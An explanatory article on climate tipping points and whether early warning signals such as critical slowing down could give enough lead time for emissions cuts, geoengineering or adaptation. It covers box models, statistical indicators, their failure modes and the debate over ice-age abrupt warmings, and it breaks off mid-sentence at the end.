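# Whether early warning of climate tipping points would come in time to act

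## Climate tipping points and what acting in time means

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself and becomes hard or impossible to reverse. *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008) introduced the term "tipping element" for a large part of the Earth system that may have such a threshold. Candidates include the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, warm-water coral reefs and the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold deep water south. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. According to the 160-author assessment by Global Tipping Points (2025), coral reefs are already crossing their threshold at this level of warming, and parts of the polar ice sheets may have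 crossed theirs.

Researchers hope to detect early warning signals, which are measurable changes that may show a system is nearing its tipping point. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond, and whether it does depends on how the system tips, how fast it then changes and what the response is.

### A ball in a valley

A climate system can be compared to a ball resting on the floor of one of two valleys separated by a ridge. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current. Weather and other small disturbances push the ball, but it rolls back to the valley floor, so each floor is a stable state. A system with two valleys has alternative stable states, meaning it could be in either one under the same outside conditions.

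The forcing is the outside influence that reshapes the landscape. For climate, this is usually warming from greenhouse gases, or a consequence of warming such as meltwater running into the sea. As the forcing increases, the ball's valley grows shallower and the ridge beside it sinks. The ball's resting place may hardly move, but the ball returns to it more slowly after each nudge. Most early warning methods try to measure this effect, called critical slowing down. At the tipping point, the valley floor and the ridge top meet, the valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the other valley.

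Feedbacks shape the landscape. A feedback is a loop in which a change alters the conditions that produced it. Damping feedbacks oppose the change and return the ball to the floor. Amplifying feedbacks, also called positive feedbacks, enlarge the change and take over once the ball is past the ridge. This is why a slight extra forcing at the threshold can have a very large effect.

Reducing the forcing to just below the tipping point does not bring the ball back. The first valley reappears, but the ball stays in the second until the forcing has fallen far enough for that valley to vanish too. This difference between the outward and return paths is called hysteresis. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, treat hysteresis as part of what defines a tipping point, which excludes some large changes. For example, Arctic summer sea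 ice shrinks roughly in line with global temperature, and in models its loss is reversible.

### Two vessels of water and a sheet of ice

The Atlantic example goes back to a very simple model. Stommel (1961), in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow*, considered two stirred vessels of water joined by an overflow at the top and a narrow tube at the bottom. One vessel has warm, salty surroundings, like the tropical ocean, and the other has cold, fresh surroundings, like the polar ocean. Water runs through the tube from the denser vessel to the lighter one, at a rate proportional to the difference in density. Cold and salt both make water denser, so the temperature contrast and the salt contrast drive the flow in opposite directions. In simplified units the model is:

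- dy/dt = 1 − y − |f|y
- dx/dt = δ(1 − x) − |f|x
- λf = −y + Rx

The variables y and x are the temperature and salt contrasts between the vessels, each as a fraction of the corresponding contrast between the vessels' surroundings, and f is the flow. The surroundings keep restoring both contrasts while the flow reduces them by mixing. The constant δ is how fast salt passes through the vessel walls relative to heat, R is the effect of salt on density relative to that of temperature, and λ increases with the tube's resistance. When f is negative, temperature dominates and cold water flows along the bottom towards the warm vessel, much as deep water flows south in today's Atlantic.

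With R = 2, δ = 1/6 and λ = 1/5, Stommel found three equilibrium flows. The first, at f of about −1.1, is fast, so salt has little time to build up. The salt contrast is 13% of the contrast outside, against 48% for temperature, so temperature dominates. The second, at about +0.23, is slow and runs the other way. Its salt contrast is 42%, which, with its double weight, just outweighs a temperature contrast of 81%. Both of these flows are stable. The third, at about −0.30, corresponds to the ridge top and is unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the system away from it. If λ rises past a certain value, the fast flow and the unstable one both vanish. The circulation then jumps to the slow, reversed state and stays there even after λ returns to its old value.

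A similar feedback operates in the real ocean, as Keating describes in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, a survey of the research for the news site Carbon Brief. A weaker AMOC carries less salt north, so the North Atlantic becomes fresher. Fresher water sinks less readily, which weakens the AMOC further. The forcing is fresh water from melting Greenland ice and from increased rainfall and river run-off.

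Scientists still dispute how far Stommel's two-vessel result applies to the real ocean. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A Journey Through the Reception History of a Key Oceanographic Publication*, other scientists cited his paper only eight times in its first 25 years, and took it up in earnest when larger ocean models of the mid-1980s also produced more than one equilibrium. Rietkerk and colleagues note that AMOC tipping is common in simple models and rare in the most complex ones. They suggest that stabilising processes in the complex models may override the feedback, though they accept that those models may be too stable. Keating reports an experiment in which modellers added fresh water to the North Atlantic in eight such models, at a deliberately unrealistic rate. The circulation later recovered in four models and stayed weak in the other four. More recently,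 RealClimate (2025), a climate science blog, reported that a Utrecht group had found the tipping point in an ocean model detailed enough to represent individual eddies. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, weigh the evidence and express medium confidence that the AMOC has a tipping point, meaning that it can tip under plausible future conditions. Their rating does not cover whether it will.

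Abrams and colleagues have high confidence about the Greenland ice sheet. Its main amplifying feedback is that as the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. They place the threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of global warming, a range that begins below today's level, and expect a collapse to take 1,000 to 10,000 years and raise the sea by about seven metres. The loss would be very hard to reverse. In one model they cite, once the southern part of the sheet has lost enough ice to raise the sea by more than 0.4 metres, full regrowth requires greenhouse gas concentrations below the pre-industrial level and takes tens of thousands of years.

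### Three ways to tip

A disappearing valley is only one way for a system to tip. Stommel had already noted that a jump could result from either a slight change in the constants or a disturbance to the momentary state of the water. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) added a third way and gave all three the names now in use.

Bifurcation-induced tipping is the loss of stability already described, in which the forcing rises slowly until the stable state no longer exists. The ice sheets are the usual example.

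In noise-induced tipping, the valley is still there, but a large random fluctuation pushes the ball over the ridge. Abrams and colleagues give the example of a marine heatwave that kills a stressed coral reef even though average conditions were still tolerable. The two routes can combine, because a smaller fluctuation is enough to push the ball out of a shallower valley.

In rate-induced tipping, the valley slides sideways too fast for the ball to keep up, even though the valley keeps its shape and nothing kicks the ball. In the simplest model of Ashwin and colleagues, the floor moves at a steady speed r, the ball returns at restoring rate α, and the gap between them settles at r/α. If that gap exceeds the distance from the floor to the edge of the valley, the ball is left behind. With a restoring rate of 0.1 per year and a floor moving one unit a year, the ball trails by ten units, so it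 tips if the edge is eight units away and stays in the valley if the edge is twelve units away. Abrams and colleagues regard the AMOC as sensitive to the speed of change in this way, so that rapid warming might shut it down before the temperature reaches the critical level.

The distinction matters because the standard warning signals depend on the valley growing shallower. Rietkerk and colleagues state that these signals cannot anticipate noise-induced or rate-induced tipping. For random events, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that the best available forecast may be the probability of tipping within a given period.

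### Four moments that are easy to confuse

People who talk of "reaching a tipping point" often conflate four separate moments: when the warning signal appears, when the system crosses the threshold, when collapse can no longer be prevented, and when collapse becomes visible.

Any early warning signal comes while the system is still stable in its original state. The lead time is the time from that signal to when the system crosses the tipping point.

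A system may show no obvious change when it crosses a tipping threshold. After that, halting the rise in forcing is not enough, because the system's original stable state no longer exists and it has already begun to move away from it. But it moves slowly at first, and if the forcing falls back soon enough, the original state becomes stable again and the system can return to it. This is known as safe overshoot.

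Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth System Tipping Points*, describe a system as committed once it has been past its threshold "for a certain amount of time", after which even a return to lower temperatures does not save it. In Greenland, once the ice surface falls below a critical elevation, melting continues until the ice is gone, even if the warming reverses.

Visible collapse can come long after a tipping point is crossed. *Tipping points too risky to bet against* (Lenton, 2019) estimated that the world might already be committed to around ten metres of sea-level rise. That rise would take perhaps 10,000 years if warming stays at 1.5°C, but less than 1,000 years above 2°C. The AMOC would change faster, though its collapse still takes around a century in recent simulations, which is long by political standards. It now runs at about 17 sverdrups (million cubic metres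 of water per second), and modellers commonly call it collapsed below 6. René van Westen, a researcher at Utrecht University, told Keating that in many runs the AMOC might still be at 12 sverdrups in 2100, about 30% weaker than now, and yet already be collapsing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects a similar weakening by 2100, of 24% to 39% depending on emissions, without expecting a collapse. An observer could not easily tell a committed collapse from an ordinary decline by the current's strength alone.

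Some of the public disagreement over the AMOC comes from confusing these moments. Keating notes that some researchers use "collapse" for the weak end state and others for the start of the slide towards it. One 2025 study used the 6-sverdrup definition and found that a collapse this century is unlikely. Another from the same year found that the AMOC could begin to collapse as early as 2063 under medium emissions. Both findings could be right. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* page also does not rule out that the AMOC has already passed the threshold.

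### What a warning would be for

Three broad responses are available, and each has to begin at a different point in this sequence.

Cutting emissions removes the cause of warming, but slowly. Even the rapid path that Global Tipping Points recommends halves emissions by 2030, reaches net zero by 2050 and only then starts to draw greenhouse gases back out of the air. A warning meant to prompt such cuts therefore has to come decades before the tipping point is crossed.

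Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a proposed form of solar geoengineering, would cool the Earth with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It could lower temperatures much faster than emissions cuts, so in principle it could start later. It would still have to take effect before tipping became unavoidable, and whether cooling at that stage would prevent a particular element from tipping would also depend on that element's physics.

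Adaptation, such as moving people away from coasts or changing what farmers grow, can be worthwhile even if it starts after the threshold is crossed, because it does not depend on preventing the collapse. It does have to stay ahead of the damage. There could be centuries to adapt to the loss of Greenland's ice, but there might be almost no time to adapt to a monsoon shift, which Abrams and colleagues think could happen extremely fast after tipping. People also need to know what to adapt to. Northern Europe is preparing for a warmer climate, but an AMOC collapse would make it colder.

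The demands on a warning are greatest when governments hold SAI in reserve, developing the technology but, because of its risks, deploying it only if a climate emergency threatens. This plan needs an agreed observation that would trigger deployment. The trigger must come before the system is irreversibly committed to collapse, early enough for governments to decide and for the particles to work. Visible collapse would be too late, because that commitment may have happened decades earlier.

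A warning used to trigger SAI also has to be right nearly every time. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that an action with benefits and no downsides needs no warning system, because it makes sense to take it at once. Warnings are useful when acting needlessly has serious downsides, as it clearly does with SAI. A false alarm would start an intervention in the whole planet's climate to prevent something that was not about to happen, and would make the next alarm less credible. A missed warning would leave SAI unused until it was too late. Du Plessis and colleagues add that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no time limit. "The AMOC is losing stability" is therefore too vague to be a trigger, which would need a time limit, as in "the AMOC will cross its threshold within 20 years".

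Global Tipping Points argues that anyone who waits for certainty that a threshold has been crossed will act too late. That is a good reason to cut emissions now, since the cuts limit other climate damage even if no tipping point is near. It is weaker support for keeping SAI in reserve, because that plan depends on telling an emergency from a false alarm while there is still time to act.

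## How slowing recovery can signal an approaching tipping point

Researchers can look for critical slowing down with only a record of the ordinary fluctuations of an ocean current or ice sheet, and do not need a detailed model of it.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea that slowing recovery can signal a tipping point in ecology to a 1984 paper by Wissel. Climate scientists took up the idea twenty years later, when *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting* (Held and Kleinen, 2004) proposed estimating the slowest recovery rate in the Atlantic circulation and following its trend. According to *Resilience and Resource Management*, Dakos and other co-authors searched for early signs of eight abrupt shifts in ancient climate in a 2008 study. Scheffer and others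 published the first review of such signals in 2009. The field then grew quickly, and a literature search by Dakos, Boulton and colleagues found 887 publications from 2004 to early 2023, compared with 11 from the previous four decades.

### Deriving the signal

The simplest equation with a valley that can vanish is:

- dx/dt = −b(x² − α)

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of a current, and b sets how fast it changes. The symbol α now stands for the distance left to the tipping point, so it falls toward zero as the forcing grows. Many different systems approximately follow this equation when a stable state and an unstable one are about to merge. Mathematicians call this merger a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

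The system rests where dx/dt is zero, at x = √α and x = −√α. The state falls from slightly above √α and rises from slightly below it, so √α is the valley floor. The other resting point, −√α, is the ridge top. As α shrinks, the two points approach each other, and at α = 0 they merge.

Now suppose that something pushes the system a small distance y from the valley floor. Putting x = √α + y into the equation gives dy/dt = −2b√α·y − b·y². As long as y is much smaller than 2√α, the distance to the ridge, the last term is negligible. What remains is:

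- dy/dt = −γy, where γ = 2b√α

The deviation shrinks exponentially at the restoring rate γ, falling to 37% of its original size after the recovery time, 1/γ. As α approaches zero, so does γ, and recovery takes longer and longer.

Measuring γ directly would require giving the system one clear push and timing its return. Nobody can do this with an ocean, but weather pushes it constantly. The standard model treats these pushes as white noise of strength σ, meaning that each push is unrelated to the next. This has two measurable consequences.

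The first sign is that successive measurements become more alike. If the system recovers at rate γ, a fraction exp(−γΔt) of any deviation remains after an interval Δt, and new, unrelated disturbances add to it. The correlation between each measurement and the one before, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is therefore exp(−γΔt), which rises to 1 as γ falls to zero.

The fluctuations also grow as recovery slows. Random pushes raise the variance by σ² per unit of time, while recovery lowers it by 2γ times its current value. The two effects balance when the variance equals σ²/(2γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Variance also depends on σ, so stormier weather alone would raise it even in a stable system. The autocorrelation does not depend on σ, so researchers usually report the two together.

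### An example with 200 years to go

Suppose b = 0.5, measurements are yearly, and α falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 200 years. The formulas then give these values:

| Year | Distance left, α | Recovery time, 1/γ (years) | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance relative to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 192 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.82 | 5 |
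| 198 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |

After half the time, the autocorrelation has made only a fifth of its total rise from 0.37 to 1. Half of the rise comes in the last 29 years. The cause is the square root in γ = 2b√α, which falls gently at first and steeply near zero. The clearest signal therefore comes late, even though the forcing has changed at the same pace throughout. (The square of γ does fall in a straight line, and some researchers extend that line to estimate a date, which requires further assumptions.)

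The last rows of the table are also somewhat idealised. In year 198, the system needs ten years to recover from a push but has only two years left before the tipping point, so its fluctuations would not have time to grow to the size shown.

The state of this system also declines, from 1 to 0.5 by year 150. The advantage of the autocorrelation is that in theory it always reaches 1 at the tipping point, whereas a current might collapse from any of a wide range of strengths.

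Held and Kleinen demonstrated this advantage in a simplified climate model. They raised carbon dioxide from 280 to 800 parts per million over 50,000 simulated years, until the Atlantic circulation collapsed. Its strength declined almost steadily beforehand, with no sign of an abrupt change, while the autocorrelation, though noisy, rose towards 1. They also ran the model with different rates of ocean mixing and found that circulations with the same present-day strength could be at very different distances from collapse. They calculated that knowing the recovery rate as well would reduce the uncertainty about that distance by a factor of two to six, assuming 10,000 years of data.

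### From a climate record to a trend

With real data, the analyst first has to isolate the slow recovery from everything else in the record. Held and Kleinen did this by tracking the main spatial pattern of variation in Atlantic salinity and averaging it over 50-year steps, which suppressed faster fluctuations.

The next step is to remove the long-term trend. Steady warming makes successive values more alike, which raises the autocorrelation even if recovery has not slowed. An analyst can subtract a straight line from each stretch of data or a smooth curve from the whole record. A curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that indicate slowing recovery, while one that follows the data too loosely leaves part of the trend in place.

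The analyst then computes the autocorrelation or variance within a window of, for example, 50 years, and repeats the calculation as the window moves forward one time step at a time to the end of the record. This produces a series showing how the indicator changes over time.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently a time series rises. It is the number of pairs of points in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.50, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises scores 1, and one with no overall direction scores about 0.

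Each of these steps involves choices, so a careful analyst repeats the calculation with different ones. Lenton, Livina and colleagues did this for three records from the end of the last ice age in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012). They varied the smoothing and the window, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters of each record, and compared autocorrelation with detrended fluctuation analysis, a second measure of the same slowing.

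- In a sediment core from the Cariaco basin off Venezuela, with 2,111 data points before the end of the Younger Dryas cold period, both measures rose under almost every choice.
- In an Antarctic ice core with 513 points, autocorrelation rose under all reasonable choices, but the second measure fell.
- In a Greenland ice core with only 132 points before an abrupt warming, the direction of the autocorrelation trend depended on the window and the smoothing, while the second measure rose slightly.

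Only one of the three records gave a robust signal, and it was the one with by far the most data.

The last step is to test whether the rise could be chance. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so the indicator can drift upwards for long stretches even in a stable system, and a high tau alone proves little. Analysts therefore compare the real record with surrogates, which are artificial series that share chosen properties of the original but contain no systematic loss of stability. In the most common procedure, Fourier phase randomisation, they break the record into waves of different frequencies, keep the size of each wave, shift each one by a random amount and add the waves back together. The new series has the same overall autocorrelation as the original, but any trend in its autocorrelation is accidental. If only 10 of 1,000 surrogates produce a tau as high as the real one,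 the p-value is 0.01. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used 1,000 surrogates to test trends in the restoring rate, and kept only the trends with a p-value below 0.01.

The choice of surrogate can change whether a rise appears statistically significant. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that phase randomisation may produce poor surrogates for records with gaps, and that a simple statistical model fitted to the data may work better. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a rise, but the cause may be a change in the weather noise rather than in the system's stability.

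### How long the window should be

A window has to be long enough for a reliable estimate, yet short enough that the system's stability barely changes within it. These requirements conflict badly in the 200-year example. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) approximates the standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n values as √((1 − ρ²)/n). Fifty yearly values from before the forcing began would give an autocorrelation of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.13.

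A 50-year window ending in year 150 would give an estimate of about 0.55, below the true value of 0.61 by then, because the window includes earlier, more stable years. The apparent rise of 0.18 is no bigger than the combined standard error of the two estimates, so it could easily be chance. Doubling both windows to 100 years reduces the combined error to 0.13, but it also reduces the apparent rise to 0.14. With 50-year windows, the rise doesn't reach twice its standard error, roughly the usual requirement for significance, until around year 192, eight years before the tipping point.

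More frequent measurements help, but less than their number suggests, because measurements from neighbouring months contain much of the same information. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen considered monthly data with values fitted to the Atlantic circulation and a threshold 110 years after the decline begins. With a 50-year window of data, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 47 years before the threshold. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would require a window of about 75 years, so they regard variance as the better signal, although variance, unlike autocorrelation, can also rise because of stormier weather. The usable period ends about 16 years before the threshold. After that, the average wait for a random fluctuation to tip the system early is shorter than the 50-year window.

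Systems that recover slowly need much longer records. Held and Kleinen calculated the minimum length as twice the recovery time divided by the square of the acceptable relative error. With an acceptable error of 20%, a recovery time of 10 years requires 500 years of data, and a recovery time of 1,000 years requires 50,000. Estimates of the Atlantic circulation's recovery time at the time of their paper covered that whole range.

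### Correcting for persistent weather

The derivation assumed white noise, but real disturbances persist. Warm months tend to follow warm months, and a wet year may leave the soil damp into the next. Scientists call this red noise. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, show that it can produce the same signals as slowing recovery. If θ is the rate at which the noise loses its persistence and κ is its strength, the variance becomes κ²/(2γθ(γ + θ)). Exchanging γ and θ changes neither this formula nor the one for autocorrelation. A rise in either indicator could therefore mean that the system is recovering more slowly or that the weather has become more persistent.

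With yearly data and γ fixed at 1, more persistent weather (a drop in θ from 3 to 1.5) raises the autocorrelation from 0.53 to 0.66, although the system is just as stable as before. If the weather instead becomes less persistent, the change can hide a real loss of stability.

One remedy is to estimate the restoring rate with a statistical model that allows the noise to be correlated and to change. Boers introduced such an estimate in 2021 to avoid these false positives, as Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*. Morr and Boers use more of the information in the record. They measure the correlation between values one, two and three steps apart, then find the γ and θ that best reproduce all three correlations. A second version fits the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. In their tests,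 both versions anticipated transitions significantly better than earlier methods.

The two methods were also applied to a climate model's simulation of the end of the African Humid Period, when the green Sahara dried out. The results ruled out changing noise as the source of the signal and pointed to a real loss of stability. The correction still requires some outside knowledge, because γ and θ are interchangeable in the formulas. The analyst has to assume which one describes the system's recovery and which describes the weather's persistence, normally by supposing that the weather loses its persistence faster than the system recovers.

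### Comparing many places at once

Spatial indicators do not need a long window of observations. When satellites observe thousands of forest patches, an analyst can treat each patch as a separate copy of the system and measure the variance between patches at a single moment. As the forest loses stability, each patch moves further from its resting state, so the differences between patches grow.

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, compared this approach with the usual one in a simple simulated system. They varied the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which the forcing changes. With the best possible window, the usual indicators worked only when this ratio was below about 0.1, and with a badly chosen window the limit could fall below 0.01. The 200-year example, with its one-year recovery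 time, is therefore an easy case. Spatial indicators retained some skill up to a ratio of about 1 and produced fewer false positives.

The advantage disappeared when neighbouring patches influenced each other so strongly that the whole area changed together, because the patches then no longer acted as separate copies. So Clarke and colleagues expect spatial indicators to suit forests better than ocean circulations. They roughly estimate that the ratio is between 1 and 4 for the Amazon and between 0.3 and 6 for the AMOC. The AMOC may therefore be changing too fast for the usual indicators and be too tightly connected for the spatial ones.

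Permanent differences between places also make spatial warning signals harder to interpret. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that on an irregular network the spatial variance is the sum of two parts. One comes from random fluctuations and normally grows near the tipping point. The other comes from the permanent differences, such as those between a wet valley and a dry hillside, and may rise or fall as conditions change. Subtracting each place's earlier baseline makes spatial variance a better signal, but it helps much less with other spatial indicators, such as skewness, which do not change in a consistent direction near a tipping point.

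### Koopman methods and neural networks

All these refinements test for a loss of stability, so they offer little help with rate-induced tipping. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to detect both kinds of tipping. A Koopman method calculates a large set of quantities from a system's state, such as its square or its recent values, and describes how they change with a linear rule, which is simpler than the rule for the state itself. The analyst fits a limited number of patterns, each with its own rate of decay, and uses the residual, a measure of how much of the system's behaviour they fail to reproduce, as the warning signal.

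Near an ordinary tipping point, the residual grows because slow patterns accumulate and random fluctuations increase. For rate-induced tipping, the analyst adds a record of the forcing to the calculation, and the residual then grows as the system falls behind its moving stable state.

Nathaniel and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of the AMOC, adding fresh water at different speeds. Variance rose whether or not a run tipped, while the residual separated the two groups better. But the residual rose abruptly near the threshold, which suggests a short lead time. They also applied the method to ten simulations from a full NASA climate model, in which the circulation stayed relatively strong in eight and weakened markedly in two. The residual distinguished the two groups, but two cases of tipping are too few to establish how often it would be wrong. The residual can also rise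 for other reasons, such as when the chosen quantities describe the system poorly.

Researchers also train deep-learning classifiers on many thousands of simulated records to distinguish those that end in tipping from those that do not. Nobody has to specify which statistical feature counts as the signal, so the classifier can pick up patterns that autocorrelation and variance miss. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury, Sujith and colleagues trained a neural network on a large collection of possible models, using no data from the systems they wanted to predict. They report that it was more sensitive than the standard indicators, gave fewer false positives and predicted some features of the state beyond the tipping point. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, by Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, reports that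 a similar network, EWSNet, could classify approaching transitions in real and experimental data after being trained on only nine simulated systems.

Other networks need more information. The one in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* needs a record of the forcing as well as of the system, so it can be used only where both records exist.

Du Plessis and colleagues accept that such classifiers can give longer lead times than critical slowing down. Some assign a probability of 1 to tipping several time steps before it happens. But they also find that the classifiers are still prone to false positives, especially on cases unlike their training data. This is a serious weakness for climate tipping elements, because the training records come mainly from simple simulations and there is no instrumental record of an AMOC collapse to check the results against. Newer networks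 that adapt to examples supplied at the time of use have generalized from ordinary tipping to rate-induced and noise-induced tipping with reasonable skill.

Du Plessis and colleagues also consider it unclear what an output probability of 1 means when the forcing could still fall, since tipping is not yet inevitable. Some researchers are therefore training networks to estimate the time remaining before tipping, or how much more forcing the system can take, which would be closer to what a government deciding whether to deploy SAI would need to know.

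## Missed warnings and false alarms

Early warning signals can fail in two ways. A missed warning, or false negative, is a tipping event that comes without a signal. A false alarm, or false positive, is a signal that no tipping event follows. Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the standard indicators, which researchers do not always state:

- The system tips by passing slowly through a bifurcation, where a stable resting state loses its stability.
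- The noise is simple, usually white, and weak enough that the system stays close to its resting state.
- There are enough good data, at short enough intervals, to estimate how fast the system recovers.
- The system is close enough to the threshold for the simple equation of a vanishing valley to describe it, and the forcing changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

It is often unclear how to check whether a real system satisfies these assumptions.

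### Tipping without slowing, and slowing without tipping

Noise-induced and rate-induced tipping violate the first assumption. A system's recovery from disturbances may not necessarily slow down before either kind of tipping, so the standard indicators may stay flat until the system tips.

Du Plessis and colleagues suggest a different kind of warning for rapidly forced systems. With a reliable physical model, forecasters could calculate the moving boundary between states that will recover and states that will tip, and measure how close the system is to it. They would also need to know the future forcing, which they cannot work out from a record of past fluctuations.

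A false alarm can occur when a system recovers more slowly from disturbances but no tipping point follows. Rietkerk and colleagues demonstrated this by slowly increasing the supply of fresh water in two runs of a simple AMOC model, one with a strong salt feedback and one with a weak one. The circulation collapsed abruptly in the first run and changed smoothly and reversibly in the second. Autocorrelation, variance and a restoring rate corrected for correlated noise all gave a significant warning in both runs (p < 0.01), so an analyst with only these indicators could not have told which run would collapse.

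Arctic summer sea ice may be a real example of smooth change, so slower recovery there would not by itself indicate a tipping point.

### Noise that changes or builds up

A single large shock, like more persistent weather, can imitate slowing recovery. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate model's simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which included the huge Samalas eruption of 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%, although nothing was about to tip. If each location were independent, chance alone should produce significant rises over about 5% of the surface. But neighbouring places share weather and volcanic cooling, so false signals appear in large clusters. Once they allowed for this, they found that neither the 20% nor the 24% was significant. A large patch of apparent instability on a map is therefore weaker evidence than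 it looks.

*Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) describes a more extreme false alarm in a system of two linked variables that temporarily amplifies disturbances before they die away. Chekroun and Lucarini slowly increased the amplification while keeping the system's underlying recovery rates constant. The system came no closer to tipping, but its variance grew about a thousandfold and its lag-one autocorrelation reached 0.9997, which are stronger warning signs than a real approach to a tipping point produces. To detect such cases, they propose comparing the actual recovery rate with the rate implied by the size of the fluctuations. A ratio above 1 shows that amplification is contributing to the signal.

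### Records that hide the signal

Critical slowing down occurs mainly in one combination of a climate system's many variables. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) shows that a measurement that barely reflects this combination can miss the signal, and that some measurements can show the opposite trend.

One proposed method uses data on many variables at once to calculate which combination of them recovers most slowly. In a simple AMOC model, however, that combination changed as the threshold approached. Far from the threshold, it involved the salinity of two large, sluggish ocean regions. The combination that mattered for the collapse involved two other regions and became the slowest only near the threshold. The method therefore works best with data from close to tipping, when there is least time to use the result.

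Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, calculate how much warning time a poor measurement can cost. Suppose that a measurement mixes the variable that is losing stability with others that remain stable. Its variance is then:

- observed variance = A/√d + B

Here d is the remaining fraction of the original distance to the threshold, A is the initial variance of the weakening part and B is the constant variance of the stable part. As d approaches zero, the first term always dominates, so the signal eventually appears, but it comes late.

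For the system in the previous section that tips after 200 years, an alarm could be set to sound when variance has risen by 50%. If the measurement captures only the weakening part, the alarm sounds 89 years before the threshold, with 44% of the distance left. If the stable part contributes nine times as much variance at the start, the alarm sounds under six years before the threshold, with less than 3% of the distance left. An analyst who did not know about the stable part would think the system was further from tipping than it was, so the absence of a signal is poor evidence of safety.

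Changes in data collection can also create false alarms. Rietkerk and colleagues generated pure noise and varied how they recorded it. When the number of measurements increased over time and the researchers interpolated between them, variance rose. When they averaged a growing number of records, autocorrelation rose but variance fell. Requiring both indicators to rise would rule out these two false alarms, but not every artefact. Melt layers in an ice core, for example, form only when the surface is warm enough to melt. In an artificial record with such a threshold, a warming trend raised all the indicators together.

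### Why a trend is not yet a forecast

Even if a system is losing stability, predicting when it will tip means extending the trend into the future. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that the forcing may reverse or suddenly change speed. A different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, which changes the trend. The system may also be too far from the threshold for the simple equation to apply.

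Lohmann and Gottwald tested the last problem on a simple system with two stable states that tipped at about time 420. A straight line fitted to the first half of the record predicted tipping at about 390. In a system with two variables, the trend in one steepened sharply near the threshold, so extending its early trend would have predicted tipping too late.

Assuming the wrong kind of bifurcation causes larger errors. In a Hopf bifurcation, a system loses stability by breaking into growing oscillations, and its restoring rate falls in a straight line as the forcing rises steadily. For a vanishing valley, the square of the rate falls in a straight line instead. Someone who mistook a Hopf bifurcation for a vanishing valley, and extended the current slope of the square to zero, would always predict tipping in half the time actually left.

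Du Plessis and colleagues add that the indicators can fail when several forcings push a system in opposite directions. A policy meant to protect the system could create this situation, making the indicators uninformative once the policy begins.

### The dispute over abrupt warmings in the last ice age

Researchers can test the indicators on real transitions using ancient climate records. The most studied transitions are the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, in which Greenland abruptly warmed during the last ice age. Between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago there were 22 cycles of cold and milder periods. The warmings took 63 years on average, and the coolings that ended the milder periods took 70.

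The 2008 study by Dakos and others found slowing before all eight of the ancient climate shifts it examined, including abrupt warmings near the end of the last ice age. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) disagreed about the Dansgaard-Oeschger events. They analysed a detailed ice core record, ruled out a bifurcation and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused these abrupt warmings, which would make them very hard to predict. The AGU, an American society of earth scientists, presented this result in 2010 as a setback for the hope that a warning would let people prevent an abrupt change with geoengineering.

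Some later studies found a signal only after averaging over all the events, while others found one in many individual events, but only in fluctuations lasting several decades. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) describes the conclusions as still "deeply divided".

In *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, Lohmann (2025) tested recovery more directly, by measuring how the climate responded to volcanic eruptions rather than inferring recovery from ordinary fluctuations. Each eruption is a sudden push, and averaging over many of them removes most of the unrelated variation. A Greenland ice core provided 746 usable eruptions and eight measures of the climate, such as oxygen isotopes (a guide to temperature), dust and sea salt. Lohmann divided each cold and each mild period into thirds and compared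 their average responses.

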